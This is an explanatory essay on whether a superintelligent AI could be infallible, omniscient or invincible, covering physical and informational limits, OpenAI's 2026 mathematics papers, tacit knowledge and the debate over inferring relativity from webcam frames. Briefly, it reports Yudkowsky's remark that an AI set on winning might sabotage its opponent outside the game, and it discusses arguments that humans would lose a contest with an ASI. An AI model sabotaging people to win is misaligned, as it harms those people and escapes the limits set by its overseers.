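# Would a superintelligent AI be infallible? What it could learn by reading, what it would have to learn by experience, and what no intelligence could foresee

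## What does it mean to call a superintelligent AI infallible?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI that would outperform humans at virtually every intellectual task. Researchers discuss it as a possible successor to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the all-round ability of a person, which many of the largest AI companies are trying to build. Much of the argument about how an ASI would affect the world depends on how good its knowledge and plans would be. It might still make mistakes, and some events might surprise it however intelligent it was. It might work out most answers by reading and thinking, or it might need laboratories and field trials.

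Discussions of these possibilities often treat four different claims as one. An *infallible* system would never give a wrong answer and never take an action that fails because the system lacks knowledge or skill. An *omniscient* system would know every truth, including truths about the future. An *omnipotent* system could do anything. An *invincible* system would be certain to win any contest against less intelligent opponents.

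None of these brings the next with it. Take a program that tests whether large numbers are prime and prints a verdict only when it has a proof. It never errs, yet it is ignorant about every number on which it stays silent, so infallibility does not bring omniscience. Someone who knew the exact second at which an eclipse would begin could do nothing to delay it, so knowledge does not bring power. And a thief who can dial any combination on a safe may still lose the race to a dull clerk who remembers the number. (If omnipotence means that every outcome the system names comes about, victory does follow, but only because the definition already contains it.)

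Noughts and crosses, or tic-tac-toe, shows the difference between the first claim and the last. A perfect player never makes a bad move but still cannot force a win, because correct play on both sides ends in a draw. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the game to make this point about superintelligence in his 2016 reference entry *Superintelligent*. He adds that a system that badly wanted to win a real game might act outside the game and sabotage the other player.

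Acting infallibly is also harder than answering infallibly. A system can avoid wrong answers by declining to answer, but it cannot be sure of avoiding wrong actions by doing nothing, because inaction has consequences too. If a doctor withholds a drug because she is unsure, the patient may die. To act infallibly, an agent would have to know everything that bears on the outcome. By this standard, even a sensible bet that loses is a failure, because the bettor did not know how the dice would fall. Requiring only the best decision available on the agent's information would be a weaker standard than infallibility.

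### How high the bar is

The most demanding recent definition of ASI comes from *From AGI to ASI*, a paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, published in June 2026 and since revised. *From AGI to ASI* uses "AGI" for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. The researchers expect the first AGI to be superhuman in many respects, because current models already surpass people at many things.

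Genewein and colleagues define an ASI as a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, don't qualify because each excels in a single domain. An ASI must also reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. That comes to hundreds of thousands of person-years, about the effort of a whole research field. The experts are limited to 2010 technology so that they can't meet the challenge by building an ASI first. The ASI itself may consist of millions of copies that work in parallel.

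Older definitions set the bar lower or leave it vague. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the subject, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes that definition along with Bostrom's three varieties: a mind that thinks faster than ours, a collective of many smaller minds, and a mind of vastly better quality.

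These definitions all compare an AI with people, whereas infallibility is an absolute standard. A surgeon who loses one patient in a thousand is far better than one who loses ten, but neither is infallible. The measure that inspired the DeepMind definition scores an agent by its average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones, so an agent can score highly and still fail at some tasks. The top score belongs to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning and planning agent that no computer can run. Genewein and colleagues point out that even AIXI does not obtain the highest reward in every environment.

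### Reading, acting and know-how

A system can gain knowledge from the existing record, meaning everything humans have written down, measured and stored, or from experience, meaning data that its own actions produce in the world or in a simulation. Machines have an obvious advantage with the record because today's language models can take in several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet. They could also have an advantage with experience, because many copies can act at once and pool what they learn. But Genewein and colleagues warn that a recording of what somebody else did and saw can lack the causal information an agent needs to make decisions.

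Philosophers distinguish knowing *that* something is the case from knowing *how* to do something. A person may know that a bicycle stays upright when the rider steers into the fall, and still be unable to ride one. Gilbert Ryle, who made the distinction famous in the 1940s, argued that skill cannot consist of consulting facts. Consulting a rule is itself something one can do well or badly, so if every skilled act required consulting a rule first, consulting that rule would require another rule, and so on without end. Other philosophers hold that know-how is knowledge of facts after all, for example the fact that *this* is how one balances. On either view, an AI that learns by reading would find it hard to get what the cyclist knows from a book.

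Sotala retells a case from the psychologist Gary Klein's research on experts. A fire lieutenant led his crew into a house with what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was hotter than it should have been and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed just after they left, because the main fire was in a basement he did not know existed. He at first attributed his decision to extrasensory perception, and explained which of his expectations the fire had violated only in a later interview. The interview put part of his know-how in writing, but reading it would not enable a novice to sense in time that something was wrong with a room. To be infallible in action, a system would need that ability as well as the facts.

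### Laplace's intellect

The idea of a mind that foresees everything is much older than computing. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew, at one instant, all the forces of nature and the position of every object, and could analyse all of this. It could describe the motions of the largest bodies and the lightest atoms in a single formula. For such an intellect, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as clearly as the past. He thought astronomy offered a "feeble idea" of such an intellect, but that the human mind would always remain infinitely far from it.

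Laplace's intellect would need complete laws, complete data and unlimited calculation. More intelligence supplies the calculation and may help to find the laws, but the data have to come from measurement. The intellect is also omniscient, at least about the physical world, without having any power to act.

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that in some systems, such as the weather, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so approximate knowledge of the present does not yield approximate knowledge of the distant future. They are responding to the common assumption that a superintelligence would have practically unbounded power. They think this assumption rests on Laplace's view of a predictable world, in which a clever enough agent could exploit the regularity and excel at anything. Their imagined superintelligence has unlimited memory and computing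 power and is constrained only by the laws of physics, so any limit on it would also apply to any ASI that people could build.

One reader of *superintelligence is not omniscience* objected in the comments on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, that intelligence is mainly about steering events and that prediction is only a part of that. A good pinball player keeps the ball in the regions of the table where she can still control it, without calculating its path far ahead. This objection seems right that being unable to predict everything doesn't imply being unable to achieve much, but Laplace's ideal of perfect prediction remains unattainable.

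### Who claims infallibility?

It is hard to find a serious writer who says that a superintelligence would never err. In 1947, Alan Turing told the London Mathematical Society that a machine expected to be infallible could not also be intelligent. It is easier to find writers who accuse others of believing in an infallible superintelligence. In a January 2025 LessWrong essay arguing that learning requires failure, Juggins says that the classic presentation of the danger from superintelligence treats it as basically omnipotent.

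Bostrom's definition only compares the machine with people, so it does not support the charge. Yudkowsky's entry contradicts it. He writes that superintelligences are presumably not infinitely smart, infinitely fast or all-knowing, and cannot bring about every outcome one can describe. But he warns against taking comfort from these limits, since a supernova is not infinitely hot either, and a flame-retardant suit is no help against one.

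Yudkowsky does claim that a superintelligence would be "efficient". Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, a page on the reference site that hosted much of his writing on AI, defines an efficient agent as one that never makes a real error you can systematically predict. For beliefs, this means nobody can tell beforehand in which direction the agent's estimates will be off. A superintelligence may not know the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but a human who expects it to guess 10% too high is mistaken, because the machine could follow the same reasoning and lower its guess. The idea is modeled on the stock market, where prices are often wrong but hardly anyone can reliably say which way they will move over the next month.

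For plans, the condition is an inequality. Let *U* be whatever the agent is trying to maximise, π₀ the plan it chooses, and π₁ any plan that a human can think of. Then E[*U* | π₀] ≥ E[*U* | π₁], where E is the expected value. In other words, no human can think of a plan with a higher expected *U*. The agent's plan may still fail, and it may not be the best plan there is.

Efficiency falls well short of infallibility but is still a very strong assumption. Arbital concedes that nobody has seen an agent whose plans are efficient outside very limited domains. Even the chess programs of the day, which were far stronger than any human player, made some moves that looked like mistakes and may have been. A commenter on the page objects that few arguments about the dangers of AI need to assume efficiency, because a system can be dangerous while it is smarter than people in some ways and weaker in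 others. The reply accepts that efficiency is often a stronger premise than the conclusion requires.

Metaphors may be partly why some readers imagine a superintelligence as all-seeing. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares a superintelligence to a time machine that looks up the future result of every possible output and then picks the best one. The metaphor is meant to stop people from imagining a humanlike mind that they could persuade. The same page warns that the time machine is strictly more powerful than any real superintelligence, since it could break a 4096-bit encryption key at once by seeing which key works. Readers who remember the metaphor but forget the warning are imagining Laplace's all-knowing intellect with the added ability to act.

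The charge returned with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* holds that they assume greater intelligence and speed translate directly into "omnipotent control". But in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the book's website, they grant that minds a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. They compare it to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the shop and back and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast cuts the ride to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast. Of the four claims, they come close to making only one, invincibility. *Resources for Chapter 6*, on the same website, accompanies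 a chapter titled "We'd Lose".

### Six kinds of limit

The DeepMind authors state flatly that an ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they sort the reasons into six kinds.

| Kind of limit | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | No signal outruns light. Physics also caps the speed of computation and the information that a finite region can hold, and it sets a minimum energy cost for erasing information. |
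| Real time | Weather, organisms, economies and societies run at their own pace. Where no simulation is precise enough, an experiment takes as long as the process does. |
| Physical manipulation | Finite space and energy rule out some logically possible arrangements of matter. Building the others takes time, energy and materials. |
| Ignorance | Knowledge is incomplete and measurements have finite precision, which restricts both prediction and control. |
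| Complexity | Some problems may have solutions that no practical amount of computing can find. |
| Logic | No algorithm can settle every mathematical question, or tell for every program whether it will ever stop. |

These limits affect the four claims differently. Ignorance and logic are enough to rule out omniscience, and physics is enough to rule out omnipotence. Despite all six limits, a system might still give infallible answers, provided that it could always recognise what it did not know and stay silent. It could not act infallibly, because an agent with incomplete knowledge has to act anyway. The limits in the table do not rule out invincibility, since human opponents face the same limits and start from a weaker position.

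Genewein and colleagues caution that the limits in the table do not easily show whether an ASI could perform a particular feat, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. The complexity bounds, for instance, often describe the worst case, and approximate methods often do far better in practice. Sotala similarly argues that the limits on prediction are real, but that they do not imply humans are already close to them.

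None of the six rules out a cure for ageing or guarantees one. A candidate treatment would have to be tested in bodies as they age in real time, unless biologists' existing data allowed a simulation good enough to replace most of the trial. That depends on what the data contain, which can't be determined from a general theory of intelligence.

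## How far can a system get by absorbing what humans already know?

Published research may contain discoveries that nobody has noticed. The information scientist Don Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge" in 1986 and gave what is now the standard example. Some medical papers reported that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous, makes platelets less likely to clump and relaxes blood vessels. Others reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have thick blood, sticky platelets and blood vessels that tighten too readily. The two groups of researchers hardly knew of each other's work. Swanson, who had no medical training, connected their findings and suggested that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients.

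Three years later, a small controlled trial partly supported his hypothesis. Fish oil helped patients whose Raynaud's occurred on its own, but not those who had it as part of another disease. Reading had produced a good hypothesis, but it took a trial to show which patients it applied to. Even if fish oil thins the blood and thick blood worsens Raynaud's, the combined effect may be too weak to matter, or the body may compensate for it.

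A machine could do this on a scale that no person could. If science consists of 10,000 specialities, there are about 50 million pairs to compare, and few people know more than a handful of fields well. Today's language models already find work that specialists have missed. OpenAI's GPT-5 found existing papers that solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which is a good example of what Swanson had in mind. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, had missed those papers. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts how an OpenAI manager announced in October 2025 that the model had solved ten "open" problems itself, and how the company was embarrassed when Bloom replied that "open" only meant that he didn't know of a solution.

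### Mathematics, where no laboratory is needed

Mathematics is the most favourable case for a system that only reads and thinks, because checking a proof requires no experiment. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, largely the work of an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s.

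International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. These figures don't give a success rate, because one problem can produce several manuscripts and OpenAI did not say which problems the model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to publish the failures too.

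Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that the main results of 300 of the 719 manuscripts, about 42%, came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. There were originally 722 manuscripts, but OpenAI withdrew three within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three, and the other two depended on that argument. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, repairing proofs in some and correcting the statement of a result in others.

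Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but expects some of the proofs without a Lean version to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The same article quotes Alex Townsend of Cornell, who thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. If OpenAI had published only those, it would have made far fewer false claims, but it would have said nothing about the other 419 manuscripts.

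Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. But a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out about ten earlier OpenAI results. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework underlying particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. It called this part of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem description expressly excludes the weak sense of "existence" that OpenAI's proof establishes. If he is right, the proof could be correct but answer a different question from the prize problem.

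The formal proof can also differ from the written one. In September OpenAI published a solution to another prize problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not match the paper's argument. Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Mathematicians who believe the result is correct have struggled to learn anything from the 166-page manuscript, and one of them told NPR that "the paper is not written for humans" (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

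The shortage of formal proofs may not last. In early September 2026, a group of Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into code a computer can check, and by November Anthropic could do it in 30 hours. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also describes how the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages that no single person had fully understood.

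Several of the successes resemble Swanson's discovery. The key step in one proof by OpenAI's model Astra combined ideas from two papers, from 2016 and 2019, and Scientific American attributes the proof to superhuman patience for assembling pieces of a puzzle rather than to a profound leap. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given a fixed number of points in a plane. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematical work, said that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard suspects human mathematicians had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true.

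So a system can go well beyond the experts by recombining what they wrote, and the result can be important even if each idea in it is old. But mathematics also involves learning from experience. When a model submits a proof to Lean and tries again after a rejection, it is acting and observing what happens. This kind of experience is fast and takes few resources, but nobody can check a new drug that way.

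### What people never wrote down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, summed up tacit knowledge as "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a familiar face among thousands, for example, without being able to say how. The sociologist Harry Collins found a case in physics in the early 1970s, when British laboratories were trying to copy a new kind of laser. No group he studied succeeded using published papers alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with someone who already had a working laser, and the original builders had not known to mention some of the details that mattered.

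Machines can learn some tacit knowledge, including Polanyi's own example, recognising faces. Computers now do this very well, although nobody wrote down the rules, because they learn from huge numbers of photographs. Pictures or text may contain enough information about a skill for a machine to learn it, even when people can't explain how they do it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, used to think that an intelligent machine would have to act in the world, or in a simulation of it, to connect words with things. In *The Infinity Machine* he says he misjudged this, and that language contains more information about the world than he had thought. One reason he gives is that the people who rate a language model's answers have experienced the world themselves.

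Less of what people learn by touch gets recorded. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether language models help beginners do laboratory work. They gave 153 novices a series of biology tasks in a physical laboratory. One group could use mid-2025 language models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. Four people (5.2%) in the first group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the second, so the trial found no sign of a benefit on its main measure.

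So few people finished that the main measure could have detected only a very large effect. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers then pooled the tasks and estimated that a participant with a language model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with either a modest hindrance or a doubling of the success rate. The estimate also deserves less weight than a planned one because the researchers chose it after seeing the data.

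Models of that generation did very well on written tests of biology, so the result suggests that most of what the novices lacked isn't written down. But it doesn't show how much a superintelligence could teach them. The models were a year out of date by the autumn of 2026, and the trial measured what beginners could do with advice. A system that watched through a camera and corrected their hand movements might help them much more, and one that controlled its own robots would have to learn the skill itself.

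Other knowledge often goes unrecorded because it is local and short-lived. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could gather "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples was the shipper who makes a living by filling empty holds on cargo steamers and has to know which ship has room this week. Sensors and online markets record much more of this knowledge now than in Hayek's day, and an AI could read all of those records at once. But some local knowledge does not exist until somebody acts. For example, a shopkeeper may not know how low a price she would accept until a customer makes an offer.

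Scientists also leave out many of their failures. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the US drug regulator's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what journals had published. In the journals, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, but the regulator had judged only 51% of the 74 to be positive. Most of the others were either never published or presented as successful. A system that read only the journals might suspect that results were missing, because such a high success rate is implausible, but it would still have trouble telling which drugs owed their reputation to the missing results.

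Finally, some of what people did write down is wrong. Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups. The company describes all of them as minor and correctable. A machine could find these errors by reading, because a proof contains everything needed to check it. With a laboratory result, a reader can spot a suspicious statistic or a doctored image, but often has to repeat the experiment to know whether the effect is real. In 2012 Glenn Begley and Lee Ellis reported that scientists at the drug company Amgen had tried to confirm 53 landmark findings in cancer research and had succeeded with six.

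### The abstraction barrier

All these gaps concern facts and skills. Genewein and colleagues describe a further obstacle they call the abstraction barrier. A system that learns from human texts adopts the concepts people use to sort the world. It might combine those concepts better than any person and still be unable to form new ones.

In 1770, chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, and they described their experiments in those terms. A system trained on all the chemistry written up to then could become the best phlogiston chemist who ever lived without arriving at the idea of oxygen. But the same literature recorded that metals gain weight when they turn to ash, which is hard to explain if they are losing phlogiston. Evidence against a theory can survive in records written in that theory's terms, so a good enough reader might have noticed the problem,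 as Antoine Lavoisier did.

Genewein and colleagues leave open whether such obstacles would be negligible or substantial. They expect that systems might overcome a shortage of good training data fairly smoothly if they learn from data they generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. Such data need not be sorted into human concepts. Genewein and colleagues also consider new AI paradigms as one route to superintelligence, and a barrier for systems that learn by imitating human text need not hold for a different kind of learner.

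Chess offers some evidence that AI can form concepts beyond those humans already have. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game only by playing against itself. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from its internal workings that do not appear in human games, and taught them to four grandmasters, who then did better on positions that called for them. But AlphaZero got these concepts from experience, in a game whose rules a computer can simulate perfectly, so the result leaves open whether a system could form such concepts by reading alone.

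### The Einstein test

Hassabis has proposed testing this by training an AI on nothing later than 1911 and seeing whether it can arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. In another version, the texts stop before 1905 and the AI has to arrive at special relativity. Hassabis thinks current systems clearly couldn't do it. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, has suggested a similar test using a recent discovery that the model doesn't yet know about. He argues that science depends less on students who can answer every question than on those who question what everyone else has missed.

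How much of general relativity an AI could learn by reading depends heavily on its cutoff date. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s. Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable in 1907, and his first calculation of how gravity bends light in 1911. An AI with a 1911 cutoff could therefore read several of the theory's ingredients, but it would still have to see that they belong together and find the equations, which took Einstein years. With a 1906 cutoff, it would also have to come up with the idea about gravity and acceleration.

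Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has run a small version of the experiment. He trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900. According to AI Productivity, the text came from library collections and American newspapers, and Hla filtered out references to Einstein, relativity and quantum mechanics. He then trained the model further on about 2,600 physics texts by authors such as Newton, Faraday and Maxwell, and on some 53,000 questions with answers. Finally, he showed it experimental observations that had led to modern physics.

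The model produced a few striking sentences. It once concluded from experiments on light that light must come in separate pieces, which sounds like the quantum theory that Einstein proposed in 1905. At other times it explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers. It is hard to give the model much credit for the better answers, because its training text included Newton's work, and Newton thought that light consisted of particles.

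The choice of prompts helped too. Physicists in 1900 had many puzzling results and didn't know which would overturn their theories and which would turn out to be mistakes. An experimenter today knows, and does part of the discoverer's work by showing the model the right few observations. Hindsight also affects the scoring, because someone who knows quantum theory can pick out the one sentence that resembles it from pages of output. A fairer test would give the model all the puzzling results of the period, including the mistaken ones, and set the criteria for success beforehand.

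Old texts often reach us with later additions, which can leak information into a model's training data. Talkie, a larger model with 13 billion parameters and training text that runs up to 1930, could name Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936. Its developers built a filter to catch anachronistic words, but it remains imperfect, according to BestHub's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s Relativity?*. They also took the examples that teach the model to answer questions from sources such as old letters, recipes and etiquette manuals, to avoid introducing modern ideas. Talkie cannot take Hassabis's test, since relativity was well known by 1930, but it shows how hard it is to keep later information out of the training data. If a model passed the test, its developers would first have to rule out that its training text contained the answer.

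We can learn very little from a small model's failure to invent relativity. Models of a few billion parameters are poor at research-level physics even when their training data include a century of textbooks on relativity, so they are unlikely to invent it without those textbooks. Anyone building a larger model would soon run short of text, because developers train the leading models on trillions of tokens and far less digitised text survives from before 1911. Much of that text is also badly scanned. Talkie's developers found that models trained on raw scans reached only about 30% of the performance of models trained on hand-transcribed text, and that cleaning the scans automatically raised this to about 70%.

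Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks language models would fail for a deeper reason. He starts from Einstein's account of how science works, in which a scientist leaps from experience to a set of axioms, deduces their consequences and compares those with experience. Zahavy concedes that a current language model could plausibly do the deduction if it were given Einstein's axioms. But before 1915 there was too little experimental evidence to reach those axioms by generalising from data, and nobody could have deduced them from the accepted theory, because they contradicted it. Zahavy concludes that inventing a hypothesis is a separate ability, which he thinks language models lack.

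One reply to Zahavy's argument is that Einstein had the same scanty evidence. Some process led from that evidence, together with ordinary experience of the world, to the right assumptions, and the argument does not show that a machine could never carry out such a process. (Yudkowsky makes the much stronger claim that an ideal reasoner could be considering general relativity as a hypothesis after seeing a few frames of video of a falling apple.) Instead of leaping to the right axioms as Einstein did, a machine could also propose a great many sets of them, work out what each implies and discard those that contradict known observations. But there are endlessly many axioms to try, so the machine would need a good sense of which ones are promising.

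If a system did come up with the right theories, it could at least recognise them by checking them against existing observations. Nineteenth-century astronomers had found that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. In November 1915 Einstein calculated the shift from his new theory and got the same number, with no new observations needed. Testing his prediction about the bending of starlight did require new observations, which astronomers made during the solar eclipse of 1919.

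## How much could an ideal reasoner infer from very little data?

Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple comes from *That Alien Message*, his 2008 parable. Stars begin to flicker, about one a second, and astronomers read the changes as ones and zeros. The message lasts a month and a half and contains 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than one uncompressed frame from a basic webcam. After studying it for years, a civilisation with an average IQ of 140 has two leading theories. One is that the message shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by simple rules. A second message ten years later fits the five-dimensional theory and counts against the other. More pictures arrive every ten years, and from these the scientists work out much of the physics of the senders' universe.

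Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein fell enormously short of using the evidence of his senses efficiently. A Bayesian reasoner spreads its confidence over many hypotheses and adjusts it by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. Yudkowsky writes that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple and would be directly considering it, though it was "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". He adds that the machine might even guess the theory from the first frame, if it could see how a blade of grass bends.

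Yudkowsky argues that the theoretical limit on what can be inferred from data is far beyond anything people achieve. He does not claim that the machine would know general relativity to be true. He accepts that one more bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that it carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with. He would also bet that no superintelligence will come close to using its data perfectly.

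### The case against the apple

In 2023 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal argued that the passage is wrong or at least misleading. titotal takes it to make the stronger claim that three frames would make Newton's law of gravity highly probable, and that one frame each of an apple and some grass would make general relativity fairly probable. Producing Einstein's equations by chance, as a monkey at a typewriter might, is not the same as deducing them.

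titotal concedes that the first few frames would teach the machine a lot. Suppose the apple turns slightly between two frames. Points near its middle then shift further across the image than points near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame can reveal acceleration. After that the returns fall quickly, because frame 21 shows little that the first 20 did not. Adding pixels doesn't help either unless they bear on the question. A superb camera with its lens cap on records no more than a cheap one.

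The frames also show no sign that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart accelerate towards each other at only about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. (titotal's figure is ten times too small, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Each would move just over a nanometre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times as much force. Apples dropped side by side therefore fall at the same rate without visibly approaching each other, which looks like evidence against Newton. Measuring the attraction between lead balls in the 1790s took Henry Cavendish an experiment designed for the purpose, with balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

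Many other theories would explain why the apple falls. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might exert a constant pull on everything. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture that is about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple. The frames don't show how gravity changes with distance either, so they can't single out Newton's inverse-square law. The classic evidence for general relativity came from Mercury's orbit and from starlight passing close to the Sun, neither of which appears in a video of an apple. titotal ends by revealing that both pictures in the essay are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither theory of gravity.

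### What a webcam can measure

A short calculation supports titotal on the difference between the two theories. For an apple falling slowly near the ground, general relativity changes Newton's prediction by a fraction of about *GM*/(*Rc*²), where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* and *R* are the Earth's mass and radius, and *c* is the speed of light. This equals *gR*/*c*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity:

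9.8 × (6.4 × 10⁶) / (9 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

In a one-metre fall, the theories therefore differ by 0.7 nanometres. If the picture is a metre high and has a thousand rows of pixels, each pixel covers a millimetre, which is more than a million times too coarse to show the difference.

At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped from rest falls about two centimetres between the first frame and the third, and over that distance the theories differ by less than the width of an atom. Averaging many drops would reduce the measurement error, but if each measurement were off by about a millimetre, it would take about two trillion one-metre drops to bring the error in the average down to the size of the effect. Even perfect measurements would not distinguish the theories, because the correction makes the apple fall slightly faster, just as a slightly heavier Earth would, and the machine has no separate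 measurement of the Earth's mass and radius.

Bayes' rule shows what follows for the machine's beliefs:

P(Einstein | frames) / P(Newton | frames) = [P(frames | Einstein) / P(frames | Newton)] × [P(Einstein) / P(Newton)]

The first factor on the right compares how well the theories predicted the frames, and here it is almost exactly 1. Any preference between the theories must come from the last factor, the odds before the machine saw anything. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner sets those odds by simplicity, so the dispute is about which theory is simpler.

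### Short laws and long bridges

Readers who answered titotal on LessWrong disputed that Newton's theory is the natural default. An inverse-square attraction fits Newton's and Einstein's theories equally well. Newton's is easier to calculate with, but this kind of reasoner considers only the length of a theory's laws. titotal replied that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols, since Einstein's compact equation expands into very long ones. But a full statement of Newton's law would also have to spell out its assumption that space is flat. Nobody in the exchange worked out either length in bits.

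Other readers guessed that a program stating general relativity might take less than a kilobyte, and compared that with three uncompressed webcam frames, which come to nearly three megabytes. Real frames do contain a lot that people barely notice. Shadows reveal where the light comes from, and the apple's movement gives clues to the relative sizes of things. Astronomers learn what distant stars are made of from their light alone. titotal answered that they can do this only because of physics people first worked out through experiments on Earth. Astronomers also spread the light into a full spectrum, whereas a webcam records only three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue.

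The boldest reply came from a reader who argued that the apple itself is evidence, because apples need chemistry and a purely Newtonian world would have none. A reasoner that could simulate every simple universe might therefore favour those whose laws allow apples. titotal meant the computer-generated apple to block this argument, since a picture of an apple requires no chemistry. The reader countered that a program for drawing a convincing apple is probably longer than the laws of physics.

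To predict a picture, a hypothesis needs both the laws of physics and what commenters called bridge rules, which connect the laws to the pixels. Bridge rules specify where the camera is, how it turns light into numbers, and which accidents of history put an apple in front of it. The camera's position takes only about 270 bits, enough to pick out one cubic metre in the observable universe. The accidents of history take far more. One commenter suspected that a reasoner minimising the total length of its hypothesis would settle on the wrong laws if those made the bridge rules simpler. Others guessed that the laws and bridge rules together would fit into a few megabytes, and that a gigabyte of video might be enough to find them.

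With only three frames, the best explanation may just describe a red patch that moves down faster at each step, without mentioning gravity. General laws justify their added length when they explain many different observations.

Taken literally, Yudkowsky's claim is almost trivial for an ideal reasoner, because such a reasoner gives some weight to every computable theory before it sees the first frame. A real machine can consider only some theories, so in its case the claim is about inventiveness. A very capable mathematician would plausibly think of curved space early, but the frames would give almost no reason to prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's.

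### Why more thinking cannot add evidence

Information theory has a general result that covers the apple, called the data processing inequality. Let *X* be a fact about the world, *Y* the data, and *Z* anything a system computes from *Y* without looking at the world again. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the number of bits by which the data reduce uncertainty about *X*, on average. Then

*I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*).

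To prove it, write the information that *Y* and *Z* together carry about *X* in two ways:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) + *I*(*X*;*Z*|*Y*) = *I*(*X*;*Z*) + *I*(*X*;*Y*|*Z*)

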